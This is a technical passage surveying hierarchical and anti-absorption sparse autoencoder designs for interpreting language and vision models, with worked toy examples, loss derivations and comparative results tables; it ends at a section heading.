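In a Matryoshka SAE, a latent's level roughly indicates how general it is, but the SAE doesn't link specific parents and children, such as the latent for female words and the "Lily" latent. Analysts have to find these pairs after training. Several newer designs instead assign child latents a specific parent during training. Most of them also use *gating*, a rule that lets a child latent fire only if its parent fires.

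### A small dictionary behind each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced the hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE. It builds on a finding by Kiho Park and others that language models represent a category such as "dog" with one direction for "is a dog" and a separate low-dimensional space in which each breed has its own point. The representation of "corgi" is then the sum of "dog" and whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

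H-SAE copies this arrangement. A TopK SAE represents the general concepts, and each of its latents has a small SAE of its own for the specific ones. An activation $x$ passes through it as follows:

1. The top-level encoder scores all the parent latents and keeps the 32 highest scores, $z_j$.
2. Each parent $j$ that remains adds $z_j d_j$ to the reconstruction.
3. A matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ projects $x$ into that parent's own space, which has four or eight dimensions.
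4. The parent's small SAE scores its 16 or 64 sub-latents in that space and keeps only the highest.
5. A second matrix, $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$, maps the result back to the full space and adds it to the reconstruction.

In one line,

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \left( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x) \right).$$

Allowing only one active sub-latent per parent assumes that the specific cases exclude each other, as dog breeds do. Each small SAE runs only when its parent is active, so the extra latents add very little computation.

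The main part of the loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - \hat{x}^{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}^{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the parents alone and $\beta = 0.1$. The second term gives the parents a reason to be meaningful and not just switch their sub-dictionaries on. It works like a two-level Matryoshka loss with a small inner weight. Two further terms add a weak L1 penalty and discourage the output of one parent from triggering the encoder of another. Muchane and colleagues dropped each in turn and saw no clear change in the examples they inspected.

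The H-SAEs were trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. They reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. One with 64 sub-latents per parent matched a standard SAE that took four times as much computation. But with $k = 32$, an H-SAE can use 32 parents and 32 sub-latents, twice as many active latents as a TopK SAE with the same $k$. For a model with 2,304-dimensional activations, the two projection matrices with four dimensions each also bring the number of parameters to about five times that of the top-level SAE alone. H-SAEs should therefore reconstruct activations better even if the hierarchy doesn't match the model's concepts.

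On the first-letter test from SAEBench, the H-SAEs showed less absorption than standard SAEs, and their absorption rose more slowly with width. Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. The H-SAE had more shared latents for all six pairs of languages, though the last tokens of two versions don't always correspond to the same word.

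The learned parents and their sub-latents are often easy to interpret. One parent fires on words about marriage and has sub-latents for divorce and engagement. Another fires on airports and has a sub-latent for US airports. But the parent's small SAE keeps its highest-scoring sub-latent even when no specific case applies. Muchane and colleagues also trained an H-SAE on Gemma's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. For "Queen", the latent for "king" words had an activation of 0.53, while its selected sub-latent was close to zero. Most sub-latents in that experiment were similarly weak, so an analyst has to check how strongly a sub-latent is active before interpreting it.

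Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, adapted H-SAE into a variant called HiSAE. It applies a second top-k inside each active parent, so several sub-latents can fire at once, and its loss is squared error with no separate term for the parents. They used it with concept-based image models, which predict human-labelled concepts and base their decisions on them. Labelling every fine-grained concept is expensive, so they trained a model with coarse labels only and ran HiSAE on its internal representation of each coarse concept. The top-level latents became candidate sub-concepts, such as "apple", and the sub-latents became sub-sub-concepts, such as "red apple". A second model then learned to predict all of them.

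On artificial kitchen scenes with known ingredients, the second model's predictions had an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 for sub-concepts and 0.79 for sub-sub-concepts. ROC-AUC is the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one, so 0.5 is chance. These averages cover only the discovered concepts that matched a known one with a ROC-AUC above 0.7. HiSAE can therefore find real sub-concepts, but the averages don't measure what share of its latents are real.

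### What gating guarantees

The invented "short" example shows what gating does. As before, "short" has activation $u + v$, where $u$ is the "starts with S" direction, and other S-words have activation $u$. Suppose the parent latent's encoder and decoder both point along $u$, and the child latent's both point along $v$.

For "short", the parent and child latents both score 1. The parent has fired, so the gate is open, and the SAE outputs $u + v$. For "sand", the parent latent scores 1 and the child latent 0, so the SAE outputs $u$. Now take the French word "court", which means "short", and suppose its activation is $v$. The child latent scores 1, but the parent does not fire, so the gate sets the child to 0 and the SAE reconstructs nothing.

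With a gate, the SAE can't save an active latent on "short" by silencing the parent, because the child falls silent too. The table shows what happens on "short" with different dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Parent latent | Child latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully absorbed, no gate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully absorbed, gate | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 90% absorbed, gate | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

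Gating therefore discourages full absorption of a parent by its own child, but it doesn't prevent partial absorption, because the gate opens as soon as the parent's activation is above zero. In the last row, the child latent writes $v + 0.9u$, and an L1 penalty would favour that arrangement over the faithful one.

The guarantee also applies only to the parent that the design has assigned. Suppose every token's activation also contains a common direction $g$, and the "short" latent's parent fires on everything and writes $g$, so the gate is always open. The "short" latent can then write $u + v$, and the "starts with S" latent, which is not its parent, can fail to fire. The reconstruction is perfect and the child never fires without its parent, but the parent's direction has nothing to do with the letter S.

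In designs with a separate reconstruction term for the parents, that term discourages absorption. If the "starts with S" latent is at the top level and does not fire on "short", the squared error of the top-level reconstruction rises from 1 to 2, which adds $\beta = 0.1$ to the H-SAE loss. Turning the latent off still lowers the loss if its replacement removes more than about 0.09 of squared error. HiSAE has no separate reconstruction term for the parents, so its loss does not discourage absorption.

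### Tree SAE and the reconstruction condition

The common parent in that example resembles a latent Cao and colleagues found, which had no discernible meaning but had perfect activation coverage over most rarer latents. For each of the ten children it covered best, they trained a linear probe to detect when the child fired, then ranked all the latents by how well their decoder directions matched the probe. The supposed parent ranked around 20,000th of about 24,000 latents.

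To exclude such pairs, they add to coverage the comparison with the child concept's true direction, $d_c^*$, and call it the *reconstruction condition*. The score for a pair is

$$S_{\text{res}} = \min\left(d_c^{*} \cdot d_c,\ d_c^{*} \cdot d_p\right),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, and all directions have length one. Both latents have to help write the child concept. In tests on trained SAEs, Cao and colleagues require both to be among the five latents that best match the probe.

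The reconstruction condition isn't sufficient by itself either. One child of the "time" latent fires on "Monday". The decoder direction that matched its probe second best belongs to a latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", and the "time" latent came third. Reconstruction alone would choose the prefix latent as the parent, but coverage favours "time". The invented example is similarly ambiguous, because the faithful and absorbed dictionaries both have a reconstruction score of 0.71 and only coverage distinguishes them.

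The score can miss a true parent if the probe points in the wrong direction. In the invented example, $v$ alone separates "short" from every other word, so a good probe could point along $v$, and the true parent would then score 0. Even with the right direction, a parent that contributes little to the child's activation gets a low score, which would be about 0.12 for "short" in Gemma-2-2B. Comparing ranks instead of setting a fixed threshold helps when the parent contributes little, but not when the probe is misdirected.

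Tree SAE, their own design, builds both conditions into training. It divides its latents into levels and gives each latent a parent in an earlier level, or an imaginary root that is always active. The encoder selects a fixed number of latents in each level (for example 21, 5, 4 and 2), and a gate then sets any child whose parent is inactive to zero. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE with equal weights.

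The tree changes during training. If a child's parent rarely fires, the child gets few chances to learn and may never fire. Every few thousand steps, the method therefore calculates each parent's *capacity*, which is the total loss on inputs where the parent fired, and gives more children to parents with a large capacity. The new children are latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens. Cao and colleagues choose the parent by its capacity rather than its resemblance to the child, and the child then learns something within that parent's range. Halfway through training, they attach the remaining dead latents to the root, which frees them from any gate.

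They also offer a proof that gating and the level-by-level loss together align the parent with the child concept. It considers one child concept and a parent–child pair that is active whenever the concept is present. Write $S_p$ and $S_c$ for the cosines of the two decoder directions with $d_c^*$. If those directions are nearly perpendicular, the lowest loss for given directions is about

$$2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2 ,$$

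compared with $1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2$ for an ordinary SAE loss. The ordinary loss is the same however the two latents divide the concept, including a division in which the parent contributes nothing. The Tree SAE loss penalises that division, as intended. But two nearly perpendicular directions can't both be close to $d_c^*$, because $S_p^2 + S_c^2$ is at most about 1. The Tree SAE loss is therefore 0.5 for an equal division and 0 when the parent writes the whole child concept and the child writes nothing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this second outcome.

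In practice, the parent also has to reconstruct other inputs, such as the other S-words, which pull its direction back towards $u$. The same pull towards the child causes hedging in the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE. The loss makes the parent's direction overlap with the child concept, but doesn't ensure that the parent represents the general concept.

Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAEs with other designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs and better than TopK SAEs on the splitting and absorption tests of Chanin and colleagues, and they reconstructed activations better than both. Their decoder directions overlapped slightly more than those of Matryoshka SAEs. Child latents of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to represent different cases.

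To test hierarchy, the Tree SAE researchers sampled 100 parent latents from each SAE, found their children and measured how many pairs met the reconstruction condition. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other SAEs tested, even when the researchers ignored the tree and searched for children by coverage. This is good evidence that the training has its intended effect, but weaker evidence of better hierarchies in general, because the loss was designed to produce pairs that pass this test. The comparison also leaves out the other designs with built-in parent–child links. Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other SAEs, and some assigned pairs still violate the reconstruction condition. On images, Grandien and colleagues found that structural constraints can make latents fire together consistently without giving the hierarchy a clear meaning.

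### Links between separate SAEs

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) links latents without a gate. Its design, HSAE, has little in common with H-SAE despite the similar name. It trains four JumpReLU SAEs at the same time, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each must reconstruct the activation on its own. A latent can have one parent in the next smaller SAE, and training encourages the parent to behave like a summary of its children.

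Two mechanisms do this. The first is a constraint loss,

$$\rho\, \Big\lVert\, f_p(x)\, d_p - \sum_{c} f_c(x)\, d_c \Big\rVert_2^2 , \qquad \rho = 0.01,$$

which compares what the parent writes with the sum of what its children write. The second is a random swap, in which training occasionally replaces a parent's contribution to its own SAE with that of its children. Luo and colleagues give a rate of 5%. Their printed formula would swap 95% of the time at that setting, but the description makes clear that 5% is the swap rate.

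Every 5,000 steps, the method assigns each latent the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own, except that the 20% of latents with the weakest match get no parent. Choosing parents by decoder direction or by how often latents fire together gave almost the same results. The researchers measured how often a parent's firing disagreed with the prediction that it fires whenever at least one of its children does. This mismatch was 21.3 for the full method, 22.2 without the swaps, 24.0 when every latent had to have a parent, 24.2 when the tree was fixed early in training, and 29.7 without the constraint loss. It was 36.1 for separately trained SAEs with links added afterwards.

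Because the links are only encouraged, children do fire without their parents. The table shows how often the parent was active when the child was:

| Activations | HSAE | Separate SAEs, linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% |

The gain over separate SAEs is consistent but modest, and in Qwen3-4B a child fired without its parent about two thirds of the time. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether these mismatches come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical. Their examples are easy to follow, though. A latent for time has one child for the scale of days and another for longer periods, and the days latent has its own children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day" and for parts of the day. A language model judged 5,000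 linked pairs and accepted a higher share as parent and child than it did for separate SAEs.

At the largest width, the HSAE's SAEBench absorption score was 0.078, about half the 0.156 of ordinary SAEs, and explained variance was almost unchanged. At 2,048 latents the HSAE's score was slightly worse. Luo and colleagues did not aim to reduce absorption, and it isn't obvious why it fell. In the invented example, the constraint loss on "short" is the same whether the larger SAE represents $u + v$ with one absorbing latent or with a general latent and a specific one, provided that both belong to the same parent. The links also connect latents in different SAEs, while the score measures gaps within one SAE.

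### Concepts with several parents

All of these designs give a latent at most one parent, but many concepts fall under several. "Short" starts with S and is also a word about size. If its latent sits under "starts with S", the tree omits the link to size. Because of the gate, silencing the S latent would also silence the latent for "short", but the latent for size words could still be silenced without that effect. Putting a copy under each parent would restore the link but use up latents. Gating also turns a relation that usually holds into one that always does. If the latent for rackets sits under "tennis", it can't fire on a squash racket unless the tennis latent does too.

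In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) designed AG-SAE to let each latent have any number of parents. After each round of training, it compares sets of possible parents for each latent. A set qualifies if its members are all active on most of the child's firings, if their combined output resembles the child's output better than that of competing sets, and if the child still improves the reconstruction when all the parents in the set are active. The chosen links then shape the next round of training.

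In a dictionary of 30,720 latents on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, 7,091 had at least one parent, and 24% of those had more than one. One latent for "appellant" in legal texts has three parents, which respond to appellate language, to forms of the word "appeal" and to parties in a lawsuit. All three were active on 442 of the child's 484 firings. The child was active on 99% of the tokens where all three parents fired, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent fired. The best single parent accounted for 25% of the child's output on new data, and all three together accounted for 55%. A tree would have kept only one of these links, losing the information that the child fires mainly where all three parents do.

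The 24% figure depends on the selection rule. In the faithful dictionary of the invented example, the child's output is only $v$, which is perpendicular to the parent's $u$, so any rule that requires a positive match between their outputs would reject this correct link. The method can therefore find only children whose outputs include some of their parents' direction, and the true share with several parents could be higher or lower.

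In a toy model with 24 known features, eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. Tree SAE and HSAE recovered none of the two-parent sets, which they cannot represent, but they also found only two of the eight single parents. On Gemma, Shen and colleagues checked the links with three tests, which asked whether a link held on new data, whether the child added information and whether a language model found the relation meaningful:

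| Design | Absorption score | Links passing all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, links added afterwards | 51% | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE, tree added afterwards | 13% | 22% |
| Tree SAE | 5% | 19% |
| HSAE | 10% | 51% |
| AG-SAE | 9% | 70% |

Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the least reliable links, so a good absorption score doesn't mean the named parents are right. It also had the lowest L0, 41 compared with about 50 for the others, which normally makes absorption worse. Shen and colleagues were comparing their own method, AG-SAE, with its rivals, and the first two tests closely resemble the criteria AG-SAE uses to choose links. The judgement of meaning is more independent. AG-SAE's single-parent links passed it 77% of the time, compared with 69% for the standard SAE with links added afterwards, 57% for HSAE and 23% for Tree SAE.

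AG-SAE also uses its links to undo absorption. It splits a child's decoder direction into a part along its parents and a remainder, $d_c = \sum_p \delta_{cp} d_p + r_c$, and moves the first part back to the parent latents. In the absorbed dictionary for "short", this would raise the parent latent's activation from 0 to 1 and leave the child with $v$. A single such update to a trained SAE lowered the absorption score from 42% to 28% and hardly changed reconstruction or L0. But the method only finds links to parents that are active when the child is, so it can't repair the most severe cases, where the parent is never active alongside the child.

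## Designs that change the encoder or the sparsity penalty

An SAE can also avoid absorption without levels, gates or assigned parents if silencing a general latent no longer lowers the loss. In the absorption proof, the parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction, the child's decoder includes the parent's direction, and the sparsity penalty falls because the parent latent stays off when the child fires. Researchers have tried to prevent each of these three effects.

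### Tied encoder and decoder weights

The simplest remedy is to make each latent detect and write its feature along the same direction. If the parent latent writes $f_1$, it must also detect $f_1$. Its score is then 1 whether the parent feature occurs alone or with the child, so no threshold can turn it off in only one case. If the child latent still carries the parent's direction, the reconstruction contains the parent twice when the child is present, and the squared error rises by 1. The reconstruction term now penalises absorption, although the sparsity term still favours it.

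In the four-feature toy model, tying the encoder and decoder weights removed absorption completely. It also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, whose directions overlapped by about 0.1, but the reconstruction was no longer perfect. When features overlap, a tied encoder can't tilt its directions away from neighbouring features.

The toy model is a favourable case, however, because its features all have the same strength. Suppose the child's own component is eight times as strong as the parent's, as estimated for "short". The parent latent could then tilt slightly away from the child, to $f_1 - \tfrac18 f_2$, and the child latent slightly towards the parent, to $f_2 + \tfrac18 f_1$. After scaling to length one, these directions are perpendicular, and with tied weights they reconstruct both kinds of input exactly:

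| Dictionary | Activations on parent alone | L1 cost | Activations on both | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 8 | 9 |
| Tilted | 0.99 and 0.12 | 1.12 | 0 and 8.06 | 8.06 |

The tilted parent latent does not fire when the child is present. Tilting lowers the L1 penalty if the two features occur together more than about one eighth as often as the parent occurs alone. In the toy model, the equivalent tilt would raise the penalty from 0.30 to 0.35. A single word rarely makes up that much of a letter's tokens, so tying should prevent "short" from absorbing "starts with S", but it might not prevent the absorption of a general feature with one dominant child. Tying is also less effective in a TopK SAE, where the limit on active latents can still keep the parent from firing.

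Evidence from larger SAEs is indirect. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between encoder and decoder directions in SAEs trained on text embeddings. The latents with the closest neighbours had the largest mismatch, which the paper gives as a reason to keep the weights untied. If the paper is right, tying would make many latents fire on their neighbours' inputs. But absorption also produces latents with similar decoder directions and encoders that don't match their decoders, so some of the mismatch may come from the absorption that tying is meant to remove.

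### Matching pursuit

An ordinary encoder scores all the latents at once. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. Their MP-SAE measures how far the activation extends along each decoder direction, picks the latent with the largest value, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the procedure on what remains. The encoder has no weights of its own, so MP-SAE is also a tied design.

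The invented "short" example shows how this works. Let the activation be $1.2u + v$, so that the "starts with S" part is slightly stronger than usual. These are the first two steps with a faithful and an absorbed dictionary:

| Dictionary | Step 1 | Remainder | Step 2 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ | Picks $u$ (1.2 against 1.0), writes $1.2u$ | $v$ | Picks $v$, writes $v$ | 0 |
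| $u$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ | Picks the "short" latent (1.56 against 1.2), writes $1.1u + 1.1v$ | $0.1u - 0.1v$ | Picks $u$, writes $0.1u$ | $-0.1v$ |

The faithful dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly. The absorbed dictionary leaves a small error because its "short" latent adds the two parts in a fixed ratio, and no remaining latent can correct the excess.

This error is the absorbed dictionary's only disadvantage. If both parts had strength 1, it would finish in one step with no error. If MP-SAE could take only one step, the absorbed dictionary would have a squared error of 0.02 at the strengths in the table, compared with 1 without absorption. Matching pursuit therefore discourages absorption when feature strengths vary and extra steps are not penalized. A tight limit on the number of steps would restore the incentive to absorb.

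Costa and colleagues designed MP-SAE around an assumption they call conditional orthogonality: features at different levels of a hierarchy have perpendicular directions, while features at the same level may overlap. For example, the direction for "is a dog" would be perpendicular to the one that distinguishes corgis from other dogs, but the directions that distinguish corgis and poodles could be similar. The assumption comes from the same work by Park and others that inspired H-SAE. Matching pursuit suits it because the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the latent just used. However, the next latent chosen need not be perpendicular to the last. In the second row of the table, the two chosen directions are 45 degrees apart.

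To test the design, Costa and colleagues used artificial data with 20 features, consisting of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Feature strengths varied around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the researchers varied the overlap between features at the same level:

| Overlap within a level | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absorption | Avoids absorption in some runs, but siblings become negatively correlated | Exact recovery |
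| 0.3 | Absorption, some of the overlap captured | Inconsistent, overlap lost | Exact recovery |
| 0.6 | Absorption, some of the overlap captured | Overlap lost | Hierarchy kept, overlap partly recovered |
| 0.9 | Degraded | Degraded | Hierarchy favoured over overlap |

The result is strong where the overlap is low, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step-by-step encoder, because MP-SAE was also the only design with tied weights and the only one without a sparsity target. It ran until the norm of the remainder fell below 0.05 or its choice of latents stopped changing. A tied ReLU SAE with a weak penalty might have done well too. The data also satisfied conditional orthogonality by construction.

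On real activations, the evidence is more about reconstruction than hierarchy. In four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. Its decoder directions overlapped more than theirs across the whole dictionary, but less among latents active on the same input. When Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on images and captions together, most latents in the standard designs responded to only one of the two, while MP-SAE had many that responded to both. These measurements don't show whether a general latent fires on every input it should.

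MP-SAE's reconstruction error never rises when the user allows more steps, so one trained SAE can be used at many sparsity levels. But it must compare the remaining part of the input with the dictionary at every step, so an input with 50 active latents needs about 50 rounds of scoring instead of one. Its latents are also harder to check against a linear probe, because each activation depends on what earlier steps subtracted and is no longer a weighted sum of the input with a cut-off. Costa and colleagues caution that the method may fit flat or categorical concepts poorly, and present it as a tool for studying one kind of structure, not as a superior SAE.

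### Keeping decoder directions apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, change the loss instead of the encoder. An absorbing latent's decoder direction resembles its parent's, so they penalise each latent for its similarity to its nearest neighbour:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big(\max_{j \ne i}\, \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2 ,$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. If the penalty keeps the "short" latent's decoder perpendicular to $u$, silencing the parent leaves $u$ out of the reconstruction and adds 1 to the squared error.

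Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents at every training step would take a lot of computation, so OrtSAE shuffles the latents into eight blocks and searches for neighbours only within each block. Two latents land in the same block about one time in eight, which is often enough over a long training run. Computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, gave similar results.

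Korznikov and colleagues added the penalty to a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 70, it reduced absorption by 65% and composition, measured with a meta-SAE, by 15%. The SAE explained slightly less variance than plain BatchTopK, but about two percentage points more than a Matryoshka SAE. Spurious correlation removal improved by 6%, and results on the other downstream tests changed little.

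A competing group has since repeated the comparison. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trained each design with five random seeds on the same layer, with an L0 of 100:

| Design | Absorption score | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Preservation of model's predictions (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
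| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.960 |

The 57% reduction in absorption for OrtSAE is close to the original claim, which is reassuring because Jin and colleagues had no stake in confirming it. Matryoshka SAEs still had the least absorption, but they preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than BatchTopK, scoring about 0.002 lower.

OrtSAE's latents have an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.10, roughly what random directions in this space would have. But the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found, including the one for "short", mostly had similarly small cosines with the letter's probe direction. This suggests that a penalty on similarity does little to prevent absorption by a strong child, because such a child needs only a small share of the parent's direction. The large drop in the score may come mostly from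 latents with a greater overlap.

The OrtSAE penalty also treats a latent that fires constantly the same as one that almost never fires, while the benefit of absorption grows with how often parent and child occur together. Common children should therefore be the hardest to prevent from absorbing. C²R addresses this by multiplying the squared similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour by the size of their activations across a batch:

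$$\rho_{ij}^2 \left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\right).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, or zero if that cosine is negative, and $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s activations on every input in the batch.

Jin and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee that this discourages absorption, but their derivation covers only the part in brackets. That part falls at first as absorption increases, and rises only once the absorbed share passes a threshold, which is about 0.10 for the median pair they measured. Minimizing that part alone would therefore leave parent latents about 10% too weak on child inputs. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ discourages this remaining absorption, because it is zero only when the two directions are perpendicular or point away from each other. This means C²R relies on much the same mechanism as OrtSAE, and their absorption scores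 are within each other's margins of error.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the overlap between every pair of decoder directions in a TopK SAE, not just the closest ones. All these penalties separate siblings from each other as well as parents from children. If Costa and colleagues are right that siblings naturally overlap, some of this separation is artificial. Jin and colleagues concede that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

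### Unequal penalties for groups of latents

Li and Ren (2025), in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, trace absorption to the uniform sparsity penalty. Their exponentially weighted group SAE (EWG-SAE) divides the latents into five groups and halves the penalty from each group to the next:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\text{base}} \times 0.5^k .$$

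The sparsity penalty is one sixteenth as strong for the most lightly penalized group as for the most heavily penalized one. If a general latent is in a lightly penalized group and its child is in a heavily penalized one, silencing the general latent reduces the penalty only a little, while making the child latent fire more strongly increases it a lot.

The absorption proof gives an idea of how much this helps. Treat the penalty as L1 with unit-length decoders, and let $r$ be the parent's penalty divided by the child's. When the child's own component is $M$ times as strong as the parent's, the loss is lowest at a degree of absorption of

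$$\delta = \frac{M r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}},$$

or at 1 if this is larger than 1 or $r$ is at least 1. That gives:

| Parent's penalty relative to child's | $\delta$ for $M = 1$ | $\delta$ for $M = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Unequal penalties work well for children about as strong as their parents. For a child as strong as "short", even the largest possible gap between groups leaves the parent latent at half strength, and a smaller gap leaves it silent. The parent must also have a lower penalty than its child, because a higher one pushes it towards silence even more strongly than an ordinary SAE does. The total penalty is lowest when the latents with the most activation overall are in the group with the lowest penalty. This should favour putting general latents there, because they fire more often, but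 it doesn't guarantee the right order for every parent-child pair.

Li and Ren say that EWG-SAE reduces absorption while matching the best designs on reconstruction and sparse probing. They also cite negative correlations between groups as confirmation of a hierarchical organisation. If these are correlations between firings, this evidence is doubtful, because a parent latent that fires whenever its child does is positively correlated with it. Absorption would produce a negative correlation.

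### Choosing L0

All these remedies add something to the standard SAE. A simpler option for a TopK or BatchTopK SAE is to raise L0 until absorption no longer improves the reconstruction.

Training an SAE at too low an L0 moves it away from the correct dictionary, and this may be hard to reverse. In their 50-feature toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to the true value of 11, and the SAE learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. Starting above the target L0 and lowering it is therefore safer.

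Matching L0 to the true number of features doesn't always prevent absorption. In the 20-feature test of MP-SAE, the BatchTopK SAE started at an L0 of 3 and finished at 1.36, exactly the average number of features present, and it still absorbed parents into children. One possible reason is that a budget set to the average is too small for about half the batches. On those batches, the SAE can save a latent without any error by using one latent for both a parent and its child, which it can't do for features that are merely correlated.

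The right L0 for a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average similarity between decoder directions as a guide, since it is lowest at the true L0 in their toy models. In SAEs trained on language models, this average can be almost flat over a wide range of L0 values, so they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, alongside probing tests where labels exist. The method also requires training a series of SAEs at different L0 values.

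JumpReLU SAEs may need less tuning. In the toy model, a wide range of sparsity coefficients gave an L0 close to the true one. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. When they projected activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs, most values were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests cleaner latents. But at 750, a separate group of latents had very large projections. They conclude that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

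## How coherent the learned hierarchies are

A hierarchy can have a low absorption score and still not make sense, as Tree SAE's unreliable links illustrate. Grandien and colleagues set out criteria for a good hierarchy of latents and scored six SAE designs against them. Earlier papers had relied heavily on selected examples, and each measured hierarchy in its own way.

### What a hierarchy should satisfy

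Grandien and colleagues first require that each latent correspond to a concept people can understand. Their other six requirements concern the links between latents:

| Requirement | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Children are more specific than their parent | "Tennis racket" is narrower than "tennis" | Share of links where the child's images resemble each other more than the parent's do |
| Siblings are alike | Rackets and serves both have to do with tennis | Average similarity between the images that activate the siblings |
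| The child implies the parent | A tennis racket also activates "tennis" | Share of the child's firings on which the parent fires |
| The parent is at least as strong | Evidence of a tennis serve is equally strong evidence of tennis | Share of joint firings on which the parent's activation is at least as high as the child's |
| The parent is often refined | A tennis picture usually activates "racket", "serve" or another child | Share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires |
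| Strengths rise together | The stronger "racket" or "serve" is, the stronger "tennis" is | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's, on inputs where a child fires |

The scores for specificity and sibling similarity need an automatic stand-in for meaning, and Grandien and colleagues use image embeddings. They give each latent $f$ a monosemanticity score,

$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)\,\cos\big(e(x_i), e(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)} ,$$

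where $e(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $\tilde a_f(x)$ is the latent's activation, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is high if the images that activate the latent look alike to the embedding model. Pictures of rackets should resemble each other more than pictures of tennis in general, so a child should score higher than its parent. If the scores were random, this would happen in half of all links. For sibling similarity, they average the embeddings of the 20 images that activate each sibling most and compare the averages.

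As a check, the same scores were computed for the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The child class was more specific in 94% of links, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. This sound hierarchy scores well, but an unsound one might too. For example, two latents that fire on exactly the same images would count as perfect siblings.

The requirement that a parent fire at least as strongly as its child is debatable. In a faithful dictionary, the latent for "short" would fire much more strongly than the one for "starts with S", so the pair would fail the test even with no absorption. Grandien and colleagues require this only on average.

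The correlation between strengths is a better sign of partial absorption. Suppose the parent feature always has strength 1, while the child's strength varies between 1 and 2. A faithful parent latent stays at 1. If the degree of absorption is 0.3, the parent latent falls from 0.7 to 0.4 as the child gets stronger, so the correlation is negative.

### Six designs on images

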